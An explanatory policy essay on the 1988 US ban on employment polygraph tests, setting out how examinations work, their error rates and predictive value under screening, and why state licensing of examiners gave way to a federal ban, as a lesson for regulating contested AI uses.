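# Banning or Certifying Disputed AI Uses: Lessons from the US Ban on Employment Polygraphs

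## What a ban, a certificate and a polygraph test are

A polygraph, often called a lie detector, records a person's breathing, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions. In the 1980s many American employers wanted to use it on job applicants and staff, although experts disagreed about whether it could detect lies at all. A legislature that faces such a dispute can forbid the use, allow it only after some kind of check, or leave it unregulated. American states tried all three with the polygraph before Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988, which banned most testing by private employers. Governments now face a similar choice over software that infers emotion from a face, and over safety tests for powerful AI models.

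### The terms

A ban, or prohibition, is a rule that forbids a whole class of use, however good the product or careful the operator. Certification is a rule that allows a use only if the product, operator or procedure has passed a set check. Licensing, approval and audit are forms of certification.

An exemption is a user, purpose or situation that a ban still allows, with or without conditions. For example, the bill that Representative Pat Williams of Montana defended in the House Committee on Education and Labor's hearings, *Polygraph Testing in the Private Work Force* (1987), covered private employers and left government employers free to test. A moratorium is a ban that ends on a set date or once a stated condition is met. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes a small one. The Department of Defense wanted to test more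 of the people with access to secrets, and Congress barred it from changing its polygraph rules until April 15, 1984.

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures, in the setting where they use it. The Office of Technology Assessment declined to give the polygraph a single validity rating because the questions, examiners, people tested and purpose all vary, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. It also distinguished validity from reliability, or consistency. If two examiners both see deception in the same chart, their readings are reliable, but both may be mistaking anxiety for deception. A use has contested validity when qualified experts dispute its central claim, that it works or that it is safe.

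### What a certificate can cover

A certificate can cover the device, the operator, the procedure or the particular use. The Senate bill in the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988) had conditions of every kind for the few tests it would still allow:

- **Device.** The instrument had to record heart and blood-vessel activity, breathing and skin response continuously and simultaneously.
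- **Operator.** Examiners had to meet standards of training and competence and carry a bond or liability insurance.
- **Procedure.** A test had to last at least 90 minutes, an examiner could give no more than five in a day, and the employee had to see every question beforehand.
- **Use.** An employer could ask for a test only while investigating a specific loss, and only from an employee who had access to the property and whom it reasonably suspected.

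Several of these conditions became part of working practice under the 1988 Act. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act (EPPA)*, a guide from the American Polygraph Association, the examiners' professional body, has a checklist that includes the 90-minute minimum, the limit of five tests a day and $50,000 of liability cover.

Passing one of these checks does not mean passing the others. The polygraph would do well on a check of the device alone, since the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources found little debate over whether its components register bodily changes accurately. The dispute is over what an examiner can infer from those changes. Licensing the operator covers more of the test, because the examiner designs it, administers it and evaluates the result, as Liddicoat (1985) explained to Congress in *Polygraph Testing of Employees in Private Industry*. But a skilled examiner can do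 no better than the method allows, and only a check on the use addresses whether the method can tell honest job applicants from dishonest ones.

Employers did not necessarily make these distinctions. Williams told the House Committee on Education and Labor that employers had come to see state regulation as a "seal of approval" on the device itself, and he blamed this for much of the growth in testing.

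### How an examination runs

A full examination normally takes one to three hours, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. It begins with a pretest interview of 20 to 90 minutes, in which the examiner obtains consent, asks about illnesses and drugs that could alter the readings, and usually goes over the questions. The examiner also tries to convince the person that the test will detect any lie. Examiners believe this calms honest people and frightens dishonest ones, which should widen the difference between their charts.

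Many examiners add a demonstration called a stimulation test. The person picks a card from a deck, the examiner asks about each possible card, and the chart is supposed to show which one the person picked. Some examiners have secretly marked the deck to make sure they name the right card, though federal agencies do not.

For the test itself, the examiner attaches three kinds of sensor. Tubes around the chest and abdomen measure the rate and depth of breathing. A cuff on the upper arm, like the one a doctor uses, tracks blood pressure and pulse. Electrodes on the fingers measure sweating through changes in how well the skin conducts electricity. Pens record these signals on a moving paper chart.

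The examiner inflates the cuff, lets the readings settle for 10 to 15 seconds and asks the first question. The examiner then waits 15 to 20 seconds between questions so that each reaction can fade. The cuff becomes uncomfortable after 10 or 12 minutes, so a single run of questions lasts only a few minutes. Afterward the examiner releases the cuff, discusses the answers, perhaps rewords a question, and repeats the run two or three times. Repetition helps to rule out reactions caused by surprise or a sudden movement, but not those with a steadier cause, such as an innocent person's fear of a false accusation, which will affect every chart.

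Examiners read the charts in different ways. Those from John E. Reid & Associates, a private polygraph firm, form an overall judgment from the chart and the person's behavior, including evasive answers and complaints about the test. Others score the charts numerically. In one common version, they compare the reaction to each question about the offense with the reaction to a comparison question just before it. They give plus points if the comparison question drew the stronger reaction and minus points if the question about the offense did. A total above one cutoff counts as truthful, one below a lower cutoff as deceptive, and anything between as inconclusive.

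The session ends with a post-test interview. If the examiner has judged the person deceptive, the examiner uses this interview to seek a confession, usually presenting it as a chance for the person to explain their reactions.

### The two main question techniques

No bodily reaction by itself shows that someone is lying, so the examiner needs something to compare it with. Cullen (1990), in *The Specific Incident Exemption of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act*, counts at least six questioning methods, of which employers' examiners mostly used two. Both include relevant questions, which ask about the matter of interest, and they differ mainly in the other questions asked.

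| | Relevant-irrelevant technique | Control question technique |
|---|---|---|
| Usual purpose at work | Screening applicants, random checks of staff | Investigating a specific incident |
| Sample relevant question | "Have you ever been fired from a job?" | "Did you take $750 from Jones' office?" |
| Sample comparison question | "Is today Tuesday?" | "Before age 18, did you ever take anything of value?" |
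| Read as truthful | About equal reactions to both kinds | Stronger reaction to the control question |
| Read as deceptive | Stronger reaction to the relevant question | Stronger reaction to the relevant question |

The relevant-irrelevant technique is the older of the two. It assumes that honest people have no more reason to react to a question about theft than to one about the day of the week. Psychologists who reviewed the technique objected that anyone can tell which questions matter, so an honest applicant who badly needs the job may react to the same questions as a thief. In screening, the examiner asks many relevant questions about the applicant's past and only a few neutral ones, then compares the relevant questions that draw stronger reactions with those that draw little. This assumes that the applicant lies in response to at most a few of the relevant questions.

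Examiners developed the control question technique to deal with some of these problems. A control question is deliberately vague, covers a long stretch of life and concerns something that nearly everyone has done. Suppose the examiner asks, "Did you ever steal anything in your life?" and the employee admits to taking pencils home from work. The examiner dismisses this and adds "other than what we have discussed" to the question. The employee now answers no, but is not quite sure that is true. The examiner has also told the employee that such questions reveal the type of person who would commit the offense, without mentioning that they serve only for comparison. An innocent employee should therefore worry more about the control question than about the stolen $750, while the thief should worry more about the $750.

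This design is more careful, but it works only if the interview has produced the right state of mind in the subject. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that even a fully computerized scoring system would depend on how the examiner and the subject had interacted beforehand. The procedure is therefore hard to certify from the outside, because two examiners can follow the same written steps and leave the same employee worried about different things.

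Other methods test for hidden knowledge instead of deception. If investigators don't know how much an employee stole, the examiner may read out a range of sums and take the one that draws the largest reaction as the answer. In other versions, the examiner asks about details that only the culprit would know. These methods are useless for screening applicants because there is no event for the applicant to know about.

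### Arousal, lying and confessions

The polygraph records arousal, the body's general response to stress. The usual theory is that liars fear detection and that this fear shows in their breathing, blood pressure and skin. But the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources listed anger, anxiety, surprise, shame, embarrassment and resentment among the states that can produce identical changes, and concluded that neither the machine nor the examiner could tell them from deception with acceptable certainty. An accusation of theft could plausibly cause most of these states in an honest worker. Examiners use the comparison questions to try to get around this problem, and the dispute over the polygraph is largely about how well those questions work.

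Examiners have often answered such doubts by pointing to confessions. One well-known examiner called the polygraph "the best confession-getter since the cattle-prod", a remark that the Senate committee quoted with some unease. Confessions are useful to an employer, who may recover stolen money and no longer has to rely on the chart, but they are weaker evidence that the test can detect lies. A person may confess before the first question or after the last one, and may do so only because the examiner has made the machine sound infallible. In principle, a convincing dummy machine could get the same confession. For this reason, the Office of Technology Assessment treated usefulness and validity as separate matters and reviewed only validity.

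### From police work to the hiring office

The polygraph began as a police tool. According to *The Lie Detectors* (Alder, 2009), in 1921 John Larson built the first device that continuously recorded blood pressure and breathing during questioning. He first used it to investigate a theft in a college sorority, and got a confession. The instrument had its basic components by the mid-1920s, and the Senate committee judged in 1988 that the technology had hardly changed since.

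Larson told his pupils never to bluff suspects into confessing. Leonarde Keeler, the examiner who did most to bring the polygraph into business, was willing to bluff. By Alder's account, he sold the same technique to corporate managers in the 1930s as a way to gauge their employees' loyalty. *Integration of Pre-Employment Polygraph Screening into the Police Selection Process*, by Handler, Honts and colleagues, dates one of the earliest screening programs to an agreement between Keeler and the insurer Lloyd's of London for periodic tests of bank employees. Companies of the period had no hidden cameras or electronic stock control, as The Saturday Evening Post's *Hard Truths* notes, so they had few other defenses against employee theft.

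Government screening followed in the 1940s at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the site of a nuclear weapons plant. The Atomic Energy Commission ended that program in 1953, partly because it seemed to add little security. Private testing kept spreading, especially in the 1970s and 1980s. Employers had a real problem with theft, although the estimates Cullen found of the yearly loss ranged from $9.2 billion to $50 billion. A polygraph test also cost less than a thorough background check.

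The size of the growth in polygraph testing is uncertain. A federal privacy commission estimated that 300,000 people took a test in 1974. By the mid-1980s the usual figure was about two million tests a year, which Williams attributed to the American Polygraph Association. He said that private businesses gave 98 percent of the tests and that the total had tripled in ten years. That would put the starting point well above 300,000, so the two sources probably counted differently. Liddicoat cited a civil liberties group's lower figure of half a million employees and applicants a year. The Office of Technology Assessment gave a figure of 300,000 employment tests in 1983, but it took that number from the same privacy commission, so the figure is weak evidence about the 1980s. It is clear enough that testing grew, but the two million figure is best read as a rough upper estimate from a body with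 an interest in the trade.

For the choice between a ban and a certificate, the mix of tests matters more than the total. Data before the Senate committee suggested that 70 percent of private-sector tests took place before hiring, 15 percent were random tests of existing staff, and 15 percent concerned a specific incident. Williams similarly told the House that about three-quarters of tests were given to job applicants. The pre-hiring and random tests, about 85 percent of the total, were screening, mostly with the relevant-irrelevant technique. The Senate committee found some evidence of validity only for the tests about specific incidents.

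Many of these tests also fell well short of the full examination. Price competition had encouraged what Handler and colleagues, mostly polygraph specialists themselves, call "chart-rolling", which means running many short, unreliable tests. At a Senate hearing, the lawyer F. Lee Bailey, a prominent defender of the polygraph, was asked about workplace examinations that often lasted no more than 15 minutes. He replied that these were not polygraph tests and that a proper one would take several hours.

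## How often polygraph tests are wrong, and why screening makes it worse

A polygraph test can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is an honest person whom the examiner calls deceptive, and a false negative is a liar whom the examiner calls truthful. Researchers describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of guilty people it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of innocent people it flags. But an employer needs to know the test's predictive value, the chance that a person who failed is guilty. That depends on both rates and on the base rate, the share of guilty people among everyone tested.

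### What the 1983 review counted

By 1983, six reviews had summarized the research on real polygraph cases, and their estimates of average accuracy ranged from 64 to 98 percent. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed part of this disagreement to the reviewers' choice of studies, so it set explicit rules for selecting studies for its own review. A field study had to cover real examinations by professional examiners using established techniques, and it needed some evidence of guilt or innocence apart from the examiner's verdict.

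These rules excluded studies that showed only that two examiners read the same charts the same way, and collections of police cases that did not explain how the results were confirmed. They also excluded a study of a single crime in which only one suspect could be guilty, because high accuracy is too easy to achieve in such a case. If one of 100 suspects is guilty, an examiner who calls all 100 innocent is right 99 percent of the time.

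The ten field studies that passed each relied on a substitute for the truth, because nobody can be certain who lied in a real case. Two asked panels of lawyers to judge guilt from case files without the polygraph results, and most of the others used confessions. Panels can be wrong. Confessions bring a less obvious problem, because examiners often get them by pressing people who have failed the test. If a thief passes, nobody presses the thief, no confession follows, and the examiner's mistake never enters the study. If an honest clerk fails, that mistake also stays out unless the real thief later confesses. Confessions therefore tend to select cases in which the examiner was right. They can also leave very few cases to study. In one set of 92 cases, confessions settled only 16.

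The office added 14 laboratory studies, mostly of college students in simulated crimes. Researchers in such studies know who is lying, but the students have little to lose if they fail the test.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Conclusions* chapter gives the following averages for the control question technique, with the range across studies in brackets.

| | Ten field studies | Fourteen laboratory studies |
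|---|---|---|
| Guilty, called deceptive | 86.3% (70.6–98.6) | 63.7% (35.4–100) |
| Guilty, called truthful | 10.2% (0–29.4) | 10.4% (0–28.7) |
| Innocent, called truthful | 76.0% (12.5–94.1) | 57.9% (32–91) |
| Innocent, called deceptive | 19.1% (0–75) | 14.1% (2–50.7) |

The remaining results were inconclusive, and the office counted them as errors because the test had failed to identify the person correctly. They account for most of the gap between the two columns, since over a quarter of laboratory results were inconclusive, compared with about one in twenty in the field. Excluding inconclusive results, the laboratory tests flagged about 86 percent of the guilty and cleared 80 percent of the innocent, while the field tests flagged about 89 percent of the guilty and cleared 80 percent of the innocent.

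The office concluded that the control question technique detects deception in criminal investigations better than chance, but with error rates that "could be considered significant".

### Why the office gave no single accuracy figure

The field average of 86.3 percent means little because the ranges in the table are so wide. The office compared two field studies that both used panels of lawyers and similar scoring. In the first, of military suspects, examiners correctly classified 71 percent of the guilty and 80 percent of the innocent. In the second, of civilian suspects, the figures were about 92 percent and 29 percent. The office suggested possible reasons for the difference, such as incomplete case files in the second study, but could not settle on one.

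Some of the extreme results also come from very small groups. The highest false positive rate, 75 percent, comes from an analysis with only eight innocent people, six of whom the examiner called deceptive. The office added that a different selection of studies would have produced different averages.

A single figure would also have hidden the lack of research on screening. Nearly all the evidence concerned specific crimes and the control question technique, whereas employers mostly screened people with the relevant-irrelevant technique. The office found no field study of whether screening applicants or periodically screening staff gave correct results. A 1975 study of government job applicants showed that examiners agreed on the bodily reactions in the charts, but it drew no conclusion about validity. In a 1981 laboratory study of hiring tests, examiners detected 75 percent of the deceptive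 responses, but the subjects were students and the test format was unusual. The office concluded that the research did not establish the validity of screening. The research did not show that screening failed either, because there was so little of it.

### From error rates to predictive value

The case against screening does not rest only on missing research, because even an accurate test produces many false positives when few of the people tested are guilty. If *p* is the base rate, the guilty people who fail make up *p* × sensitivity of everyone tested. The innocent people who fail make up (1 − *p*) × the false positive rate. So:

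**predictive value = *p* × sensitivity / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate)**

The Office of Technology Assessment worked through an example with 1,000 people, of whom 50 are guilty. Suppose the test correctly classifies 95 percent of the guilty and 95 percent of the innocent, which is better than the field studies suggest. It flags about 47 of the 50 guilty people and about 47 (5 percent) of the 950 innocent people. The predictive value is 50 percent, so a person who fails is as likely to be innocent as guilty.

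The office then supposed that only one employee in 1,000 was guilty, as might be true when screening for people who leak secrets. The same test would flag that person and about 50 innocent ones, for a predictive value of about 2 percent. Even a test that is 99 percent accurate would flag about ten innocent people for every guilty one.

These examples assume an unusually good test. With the office's field averages, a sensitivity of 86.3 percent and a false positive rate of 19.1 percent, the test flags about 43 of the 50 guilty people and 181 of the 950 innocent ones. The predictive value is about 19 percent, so roughly four out of five people who fail are innocent. The laboratory averages also give 19 percent, because sensitivity and the false positive rate are both lower and predictive value depends on the ratio between them.

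| Base rate | Predictive value, 95% accurate test | Predictive value, 1983 field averages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 82% |
| 20% | 83% | 53% |
| 5% | 50% | 19% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |

A 1988 report from the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources also used a base rate of 5 percent, though it didn't say so. The report warned that even at 95 percent accuracy, testing 1,000 people would label "47 innocent people" guilty. If all 1,000 were innocent, 50 would fail. With a 5 percent base rate, 950 would be innocent, and 47 of them (47.5, rounded down) would fail. The committee had evidently taken the office's screening example and left out the 47 guilty people whom the test would also catch.

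The committee also used this figure to criticize the control question technique, which employers mainly used to investigate specific incidents. Investigators have usually narrowed down the suspects before these tests, so much more than 5 percent of the people tested are guilty. If half of the 1,000 were guilty, 25 innocent people would fail alongside 475 guilty ones. Honest people will still fail, as the committee said, but its figure is a poor guide to how often this happens in specific-incident tests.

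For job applicants, the base rate depends on the question. Perhaps one applicant in 20 would steal from a new employer, while half have taken something from an old one. A failed test about past theft could then be right fairly often. But the employer wants to know about future theft, and most people who once stole something minor may never steal again. The office called its examples hypothetical and noted that further checks might catch some of the errors. At the 1983 field averages, a failed test is more likely to be right than wrong only when the base rate is above about 18 percent.

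### The National Research Council's study

Twenty years later, a committee of scientists reviewed the evidence again for the Department of Energy, which had ordered tests for scientists in sensitive posts. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) estimated accuracy from 57 studies. All of them concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes, although four simulated screening by asking general questions afterward. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard the main US science agencies expect of work they fund. The committee found only one field study of screening before hiring, and it had flaws.

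The committee concluded that specific-incident tests, when given to people not trained to beat them, can tell lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection". It thought that even these accuracy estimates were almost certainly too high for real investigations, because laboratory tests vary less than real ones and examiners in field studies often know the evidence in the case.

The committee judged that accuracy is almost certainly even lower in screening. The question "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer. But an employee asked a screening question like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may be unsure which conversations count, and so could feel deceptive while answering truthfully.

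Polygraph tests may also misjudge some honest people more often than others. The committee cited evidence that truthful people can show the reactions examiners expect from liars if they belong to a stigmatized group or if others believe they are guilty.

To illustrate screening, the committee imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It assumed the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, which was higher than it thought the research could support. The index is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest person, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. An index of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90 percent of results are correct, because that share also depends on where the examiner sets the cutoff for failing. The committee tried two cutoffs.

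| | Cutoff set to catch most spies | Cutoff set to protect loyal staff |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 of 9,990 | 39 of 9,990 |
| Predictive value | 0.5% | 5% |

With the first cutoff, investigators must look into 1,606 people to find eight spies. The second flags few enough people to investigate easily, but eight of the ten spies pass. Although it classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, calling everyone loyal would be correct for 99.9 percent. The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees.

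Failing the same test is much stronger evidence of guilt when half of those tested are guilty. Faigman, Fienberg and Stern, who worked on the study, made this comparison in *The Limits of the Polygraph* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003). Among 10,000 criminal suspects, 5,000 of them guilty, the stricter cutoff catches about 4,000 guilty people and wrongly flags about 800 innocent ones. About 17 percent of those who fail are innocent, compared with 99.5 percent in the screening case. Faigman and his co-authors still thought this left reasonable doubt about the guilt of anyone who failed.

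### Better techniques, inconclusive results and retests

Examiners reply that techniques have improved, and that critics judge good tests by the results of bad ones. They usually cite the American Polygraph Association's 2011 survey of validated techniques. According to a summary by the Centre for Forensic Neuroscience, the survey put accuracy at 89 percent for tests about a single event and 85 percent for tests covering several issues.

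In *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test*, Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) combined 138 datasets with 11,053 decisions. The comparison question test is a newer name for the control question technique. They estimated that the test flagged 87.9 percent of guilty people and cleared 84.3 percent of innocent ones, but warned against relying on these two averages because the studies used different cutoffs.

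Even if these results are taken at face value, screening remains unreliable. At a base rate of 5 percent, they give a predictive value of about 23 percent, only slightly better than the 1983 figures. Honts and colleagues also excluded broad pre-employment tests from their analysis, so the result supports the polygraph mainly as a tool for investigating specific events.

Examiners had long claimed that laboratory studies underestimate accuracy because the volunteers have too little at stake. In 2003 the National Research Council found neither a convincing theory nor clear evidence for this. Honts and colleagues later found that accuracy rose with motivation and was higher in field studies than in experiments. This gives the examiners some support, but relying on confessions to determine guilt would also make field studies look more accurate. Two field studies that used paired testing instead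 gave results at least as good as the average, which is some evidence against that explanation. However, two studies are not many, and Honts and colleagues themselves called the lack of variety in field research a weakness.

Many examiners leave out inconclusive results when they calculate accuracy. This is reasonable, because an examiner who reaches no decision has not made a wrong one, but it can make a technique look much better than it is. Figures in *Critique of Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* show that 90.4 percent of decisions made with one federal technique were correct, but 19.2 percent of tests were inconclusive, so only about 73 of every 100 people tested got a correct decision.

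Leaving out inconclusive results barely changes the predictive value of a failed test, because it raises sensitivity and the false positive rate together. With the 1983 field averages and a 5 percent base rate, the predictive value is still 19 percent. But how the tester treats an inconclusive result matters to the person tested. According to testimony in a criminal case, described by Honts and colleagues, the FBI had chosen to treat such results as signs of deception. Honts calculated that under this and the bureau's other scoring choices, 83 percent of innocent people would go on to face interrogation.

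A second test could help more. Suppose an employer counts only people who fail both tests, and the two results are independent. At the 1983 field averages and a 5 percent base rate, about 37 guilty and 35 innocent people in 1,000 would fail both. The predictive value would rise from 19 to 52 percent, but the share of guilty people caught would fall from 86 to 74 percent.

But the two results are unlikely to be independent. An honest person who reacts strongly to an accusation of theft will probably react strongly again, so the real gain should be smaller. The National Research Council compared the problem with medical screening, where doctors can follow a cheap test with a more accurate one. It found no such follow-up test for the polygraph.

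### The evidence on screening since 2003

Neither side has done the missing research on screening. In CREST's *The Polygraph*, a debate recorded no earlier than 2025 and published by a British security research center, the psychiatrist Don Grubin and the psychologist Aldert Vrij disagreed about most things but agreed that screening is less accurate than testing about a specific event. Grubin, who helped to introduce polygraph testing of sex offenders in Britain, attributed this to having less data on each issue. A test about one event might ask three relevant questions three times each, which gives nine readings on the same issue, while a screening test with three separate issues gives only three readings on each. Each added issue also gives an honest person another chance to fail.

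Grubin still put screening accuracy at the lower end of the 80 to 90 percent range. Vrij replied that no peer-reviewed research supported that figure for screening sex offenders, and Grubin did not produce any. They agreed that someone should pay for a proper study.

Measuring how often polygraph screening is wrong requires knowing who was really lying, which is hard to find out in real screening. *Building a second-opinion tool for classical polygraph* (2023) reports that banks in some parts of the world still use polygraphs to screen applicants and staff, and it presents software to check examiners' judgments. In a separate exchange about screening research, Asonov and colleagues argued that an unbiased examiner could find a colleague's errors by reviewing the test. *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research* (2024) objects that the reviewer's judgment is only another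 opinion. If two examiners make the same mistake about an honest applicant, a program trained on their agreement will learn that mistake.

Some newer research has better information about who is guilty but does not concern screening. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* (2026), a polygraph test for hidden knowledge of a crime correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty people and 15 of 17 innocent ones. The examiner excluded five other people after seeing signs of deliberate breathing or movement. If those five are counted as not correctly classified, accuracy drops from 88 to 77 percent.

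### Usefulness without validity

An employer can benefit from a test that is often wrong. Suppose that 5 percent of applicants are dishonest and a company hires only those who pass. If the test performed as well as the 1983 field averages, dishonest people would make up about 0.7 percent of those who passed. Of every 1,000 applicants, the company would turn away about 181 honest ones as deceptive and others because their results were inconclusive, but this would do it little harm if it had plenty of other applicants to choose from.

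This benefit requires the test to have at least some validity, whereas confessions and deterrence may require only that people believe in the test. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening probably had some value for these purposes, and that belief in its accuracy probably increased that value.

The best evidence that polygraph tests are useful comes from comparing places that use them with places that do not. Grubin told the CREST audience that in one such British study, sex offenders on probation made roughly five times as many relevant disclosures in areas with polygraph testing as elsewhere. He said about two-thirds of offenders who failed later tests then disclosed something that explained the result.

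Vrij accepted that testing produces more disclosures but questioned what the machine contributes. He said a skilled interview without a polygraph also produces new disclosures, and whichever interview comes last is likely to add something. Offenders who fail the test might also admit to something minor to satisfy the examiner. Grubin answered that his offenders had already been through other interviews and still disclosed more with the polygraph. To settle this, researchers would have to compare polygraph testing with equally long and skilled interviews without the machine. Disclosures have one advantage over charts, which is that investigators can sometimes check whether they are true.

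The National Research Council also warned that officials who trust the polygraph too much may relax other security measures, and that agencies may lose good employees who fail the test or fear failing it. It advised any agency that screens staff to treat a failed test only as a reason for detailed investigation, never as grounds for action against the employee. A private employer who followed that advice would have much less reason to use the test as a cheap substitute for investigation.

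## How state licensing of examiners gave way to a federal ban

Illinois's *Detection of Deception Examiners Act* (1963) required polygraph examiners to hold a license. In the same year, California barred private employers from requiring a polygraph test as a condition of getting or keeping a job. By 1988 most other states had done one or the other, and some had done both. American employers therefore faced certification in some states and prohibition in others for at least 25 years before Congress imposed a national ban.

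### The state laws in 1988

The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources sorted the state laws on employment testing into four groups. It did not say how many states were in the last group, but subtracting the other three groups leaves 19.

| State law | States |
|---|---|
| No law on employment testing | 9 |
| Most private employers may not require or request a test | 12, and the District of Columbia |
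| Most private employers may not require a test but may request one | 10 |
| Licensing of examiners, rules for tests, or both | 19 |

Senator Strom Thurmond of South Carolina, who opposed a federal ban, counted 32 states that licensed or certified examiners. If both counts are right, at least 13 states combined licensing with some kind of ban. Massachusetts, for example, banned most polygraph testing and also required examiners in private practice to hold a license.

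The rules varied widely even among states that allowed testing. According to the statutes Liddicoat collected in 1985, Georgia limited a test to between 7 and 15 questions and gave the person tested a right to a written copy of the results. Wisconsin let an employer fire someone for failing a test but not for refusing to take one. New York restricted the psychological stress evaluator, a device that analyzes the voice, but not the polygraph.

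This mixture makes it hard to compare the two approaches. A fair comparison would require knowing how many honest people lost jobs in states that licensed examiners, states that banned the tests and states that did neither. Thurmond complained that Congress had not learned enough about how the states' bans and regulations had worked.

### What an examiner's license certified

The Illinois General Assembly's *Qualifications for licensure as an examiner* requires an applicant to have good moral character and a bachelor's degree, complete six months of study and pass an approved exam. Its current wording may differ from that of the 1980s. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation's *Six Month Study of Detection of Deception* sets minimum hours for each subject, including ten for general theory and five for case histories. Under the Illinois Administrative Code's *Licensure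 Examination*, the exam covers law, psychology, physiology, investigative techniques, the instrument, question wording and chart reading. The pass mark is 75.

These requirements all concern the examiner. Passing the exam shows that someone knows the trade and can read a chart as the trade teaches, but the license does not certify that screening works.

Defenders of licensing have often claimed only that it keeps out incompetent examiners. McCraw (2020), writing for the Texas Department of Public Safety, argued that the state's license ensures "a minimum level of polygraph proficiency". This was a benefit in the 1980s, when most examiners were not fully qualified, according to Liddicoat. To be fully qualified, an examiner needed a degree or long investigative experience, and had to graduate from a polygraph school and pass a competency exam.

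A licensing board can also punish examiners who break the rules. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* of a bill on the state's Polygraph Examiners Board reports that the board had two staff. In fiscal year 2008 it licensed 247 examiners, received ten complaints within its authority and dismissed them all. Those figures could reflect good conduct or weak supervision, and they date from long after federal law had ended most private screening. Complaints are also a limited safeguard, because an examiner who conducts a test properly breaks no rule even if an honest person fails it.

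### How employers got around state law

Maryland forbade employers to require a polygraph test and made them print this rule on job application forms. The maximum fine was $100. At the Senate committee's hearing, an employer with stores in Maryland and Virginia said proudly that it had never been found in violation of the Maryland law. A Maryland man who had applied to the same employer for a sales job also spoke at the hearing. He said the employer had told him he needed to take a polygraph test. When he declined, the employer said it would assign him to a Virginia store, where he would have to take one. He then took the test in Maryland, with an examiner from Virginia.

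The committee described a similar problem in the District of Columbia, where an employer could not even ask for a test. But a chain store that "transferred" a worker to a branch in Virginia could fire that worker for refusing one. Representative Pat Williams, the main House sponsor of a ban, had complained in 1985 that chain stores found it particularly easy to hire people in a state without restrictions and then move them. The American Polygraph Association (1985) reprinted his statement in its journal.

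Employers could also get around a state ban within the state. Many state laws only forbade them to require a test, so they could argue that the employee had agreed to it. Liddicoat describes a case in Washington State in which Safeway dismissed an employee who had failed a test after a car accident. The employee's union argued that state law forbade the test. An arbitrator, the private judge who settles disputes under a union contract, ruled that the employee had taken it voluntarily and that it was therefore not a condition of employment. But workers suspected of wrongdoing may not feel free to refuse a test when their employer asks for one.

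In Pennsylvania, an employer investigating a theft handed the case to the police, who gave the suspected employee a polygraph test. A court held that the employer had not broken the state's ban. In Idaho, an arbitrator upheld the dismissal of a miner who had refused a test, even though the employer's demand may have been illegal. The arbitrator reasoned that the demand did not break the union contract, so the miner would have to go to a prosecutor and file a lawsuit.

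State bans still gave some workers protection. A Radio Shack employee in Pennsylvania signed a form giving up the right to sue over a test, but a federal court held the form invalid because of the state's ban. In Missouri, which had no such law, a court allowed a hospital to dismiss an employee for refusing to sign a similar form. California's ban also seems to have worked fairly well, although it carried no direct penalties. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes Sharp Limits, 69-27, in Lie Detector Use* reports that labor lawyers on both sides knew of very few polygraph abuses in the state, though this was only their impression. California may also have had an advantage over Maryland, because few Californians live close enough to another state to work there.

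Most of this evidence concerns bans. The salesman's story shows that one state's ban is weak when a neighboring state allows the test. That is a reason for a national rule, but the rule could be either a ban or a licensing requirement. The story does not show that licensing failed, because Maryland did not license examiners.

### Why licensing did not protect applicants

Licensing may have failed because the states did it unevenly and enforced it badly. The Senate committee found that states often did not enforce their rules or punish violators, and that many workers did not know their rights. If this was the whole problem, Congress could have solved it with a national license. Representative Butler Derrick of South Carolina proposed uniform standards for examiners in 1985. Representative Robert Livingston of Louisiana, a former prosecutor who had often used the polygraph, saw no need for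 a federal law, but said that if Congress had to pass one, it should copy the licensing laws of states like his own.

A well-enforced national license could have removed unqualified examiners and ended the 15-minute tests that even the polygraph's defenders rejected.

The other explanation is that licensing certified the wrong thing, and some of the best evidence for it comes from polygraph specialists. Marcia Garwood directed polygraph research at the National Security Agency. In the same 1985 issue of the American Polygraph Association's journal, she warned examiners that if fewer than 10 percent of the people tested are lying, a failed test is unlikely to be right "even with the most competent examiner using the best techniques". She did not oppose screening and thought a failed test could usefully direct an investigation, but she held that employers generally should not decide on the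 test alone.

David Raskin, a psychologist known for research on the polygraph, put its accuracy at 90 percent in criminal investigations. For employment tests, Liddicoat quotes him saying it could be "no better than flipping a coin". If these estimates were even roughly right, a licensed examiner who was accurate in criminal investigations could still do no better than chance in employment tests.

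Williams also read the House a letter from a woman who had lost her job after failing a test. By her account, the examiner did "everything right by the book" and put her at ease. She persuaded the examiner to repeat the test twice and failed each time. If she was honest, which the letter doesn't prove, stricter licensing would not have helped her, because her examiner was already doing what a license requires.

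To support his view that licensing encouraged testing, Williams cited a survey in the February 1978 issue of *Personnel Journal*, which found that more businesses used the polygraph in licensing states than in states with no regulation. This is weak evidence because legislators had more reason to license examiners where testing was already common, so the testing may have led to the licensing. The survey also covered major corporations, many of which must have operated in several states. Williams's claim is plausible, but a convincing test would compare the same states before and after they introduced licenses.

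Both explanations are partly right, but they account for different problems. Weak enforcement let employers evade state law and poor examiners stay in business, but even with good enforcement, an honest applicant could fail a proper test given by a qualified examiner. Screening made up about 85 percent of private testing, so this second problem would have remained large even under a uniform national license.

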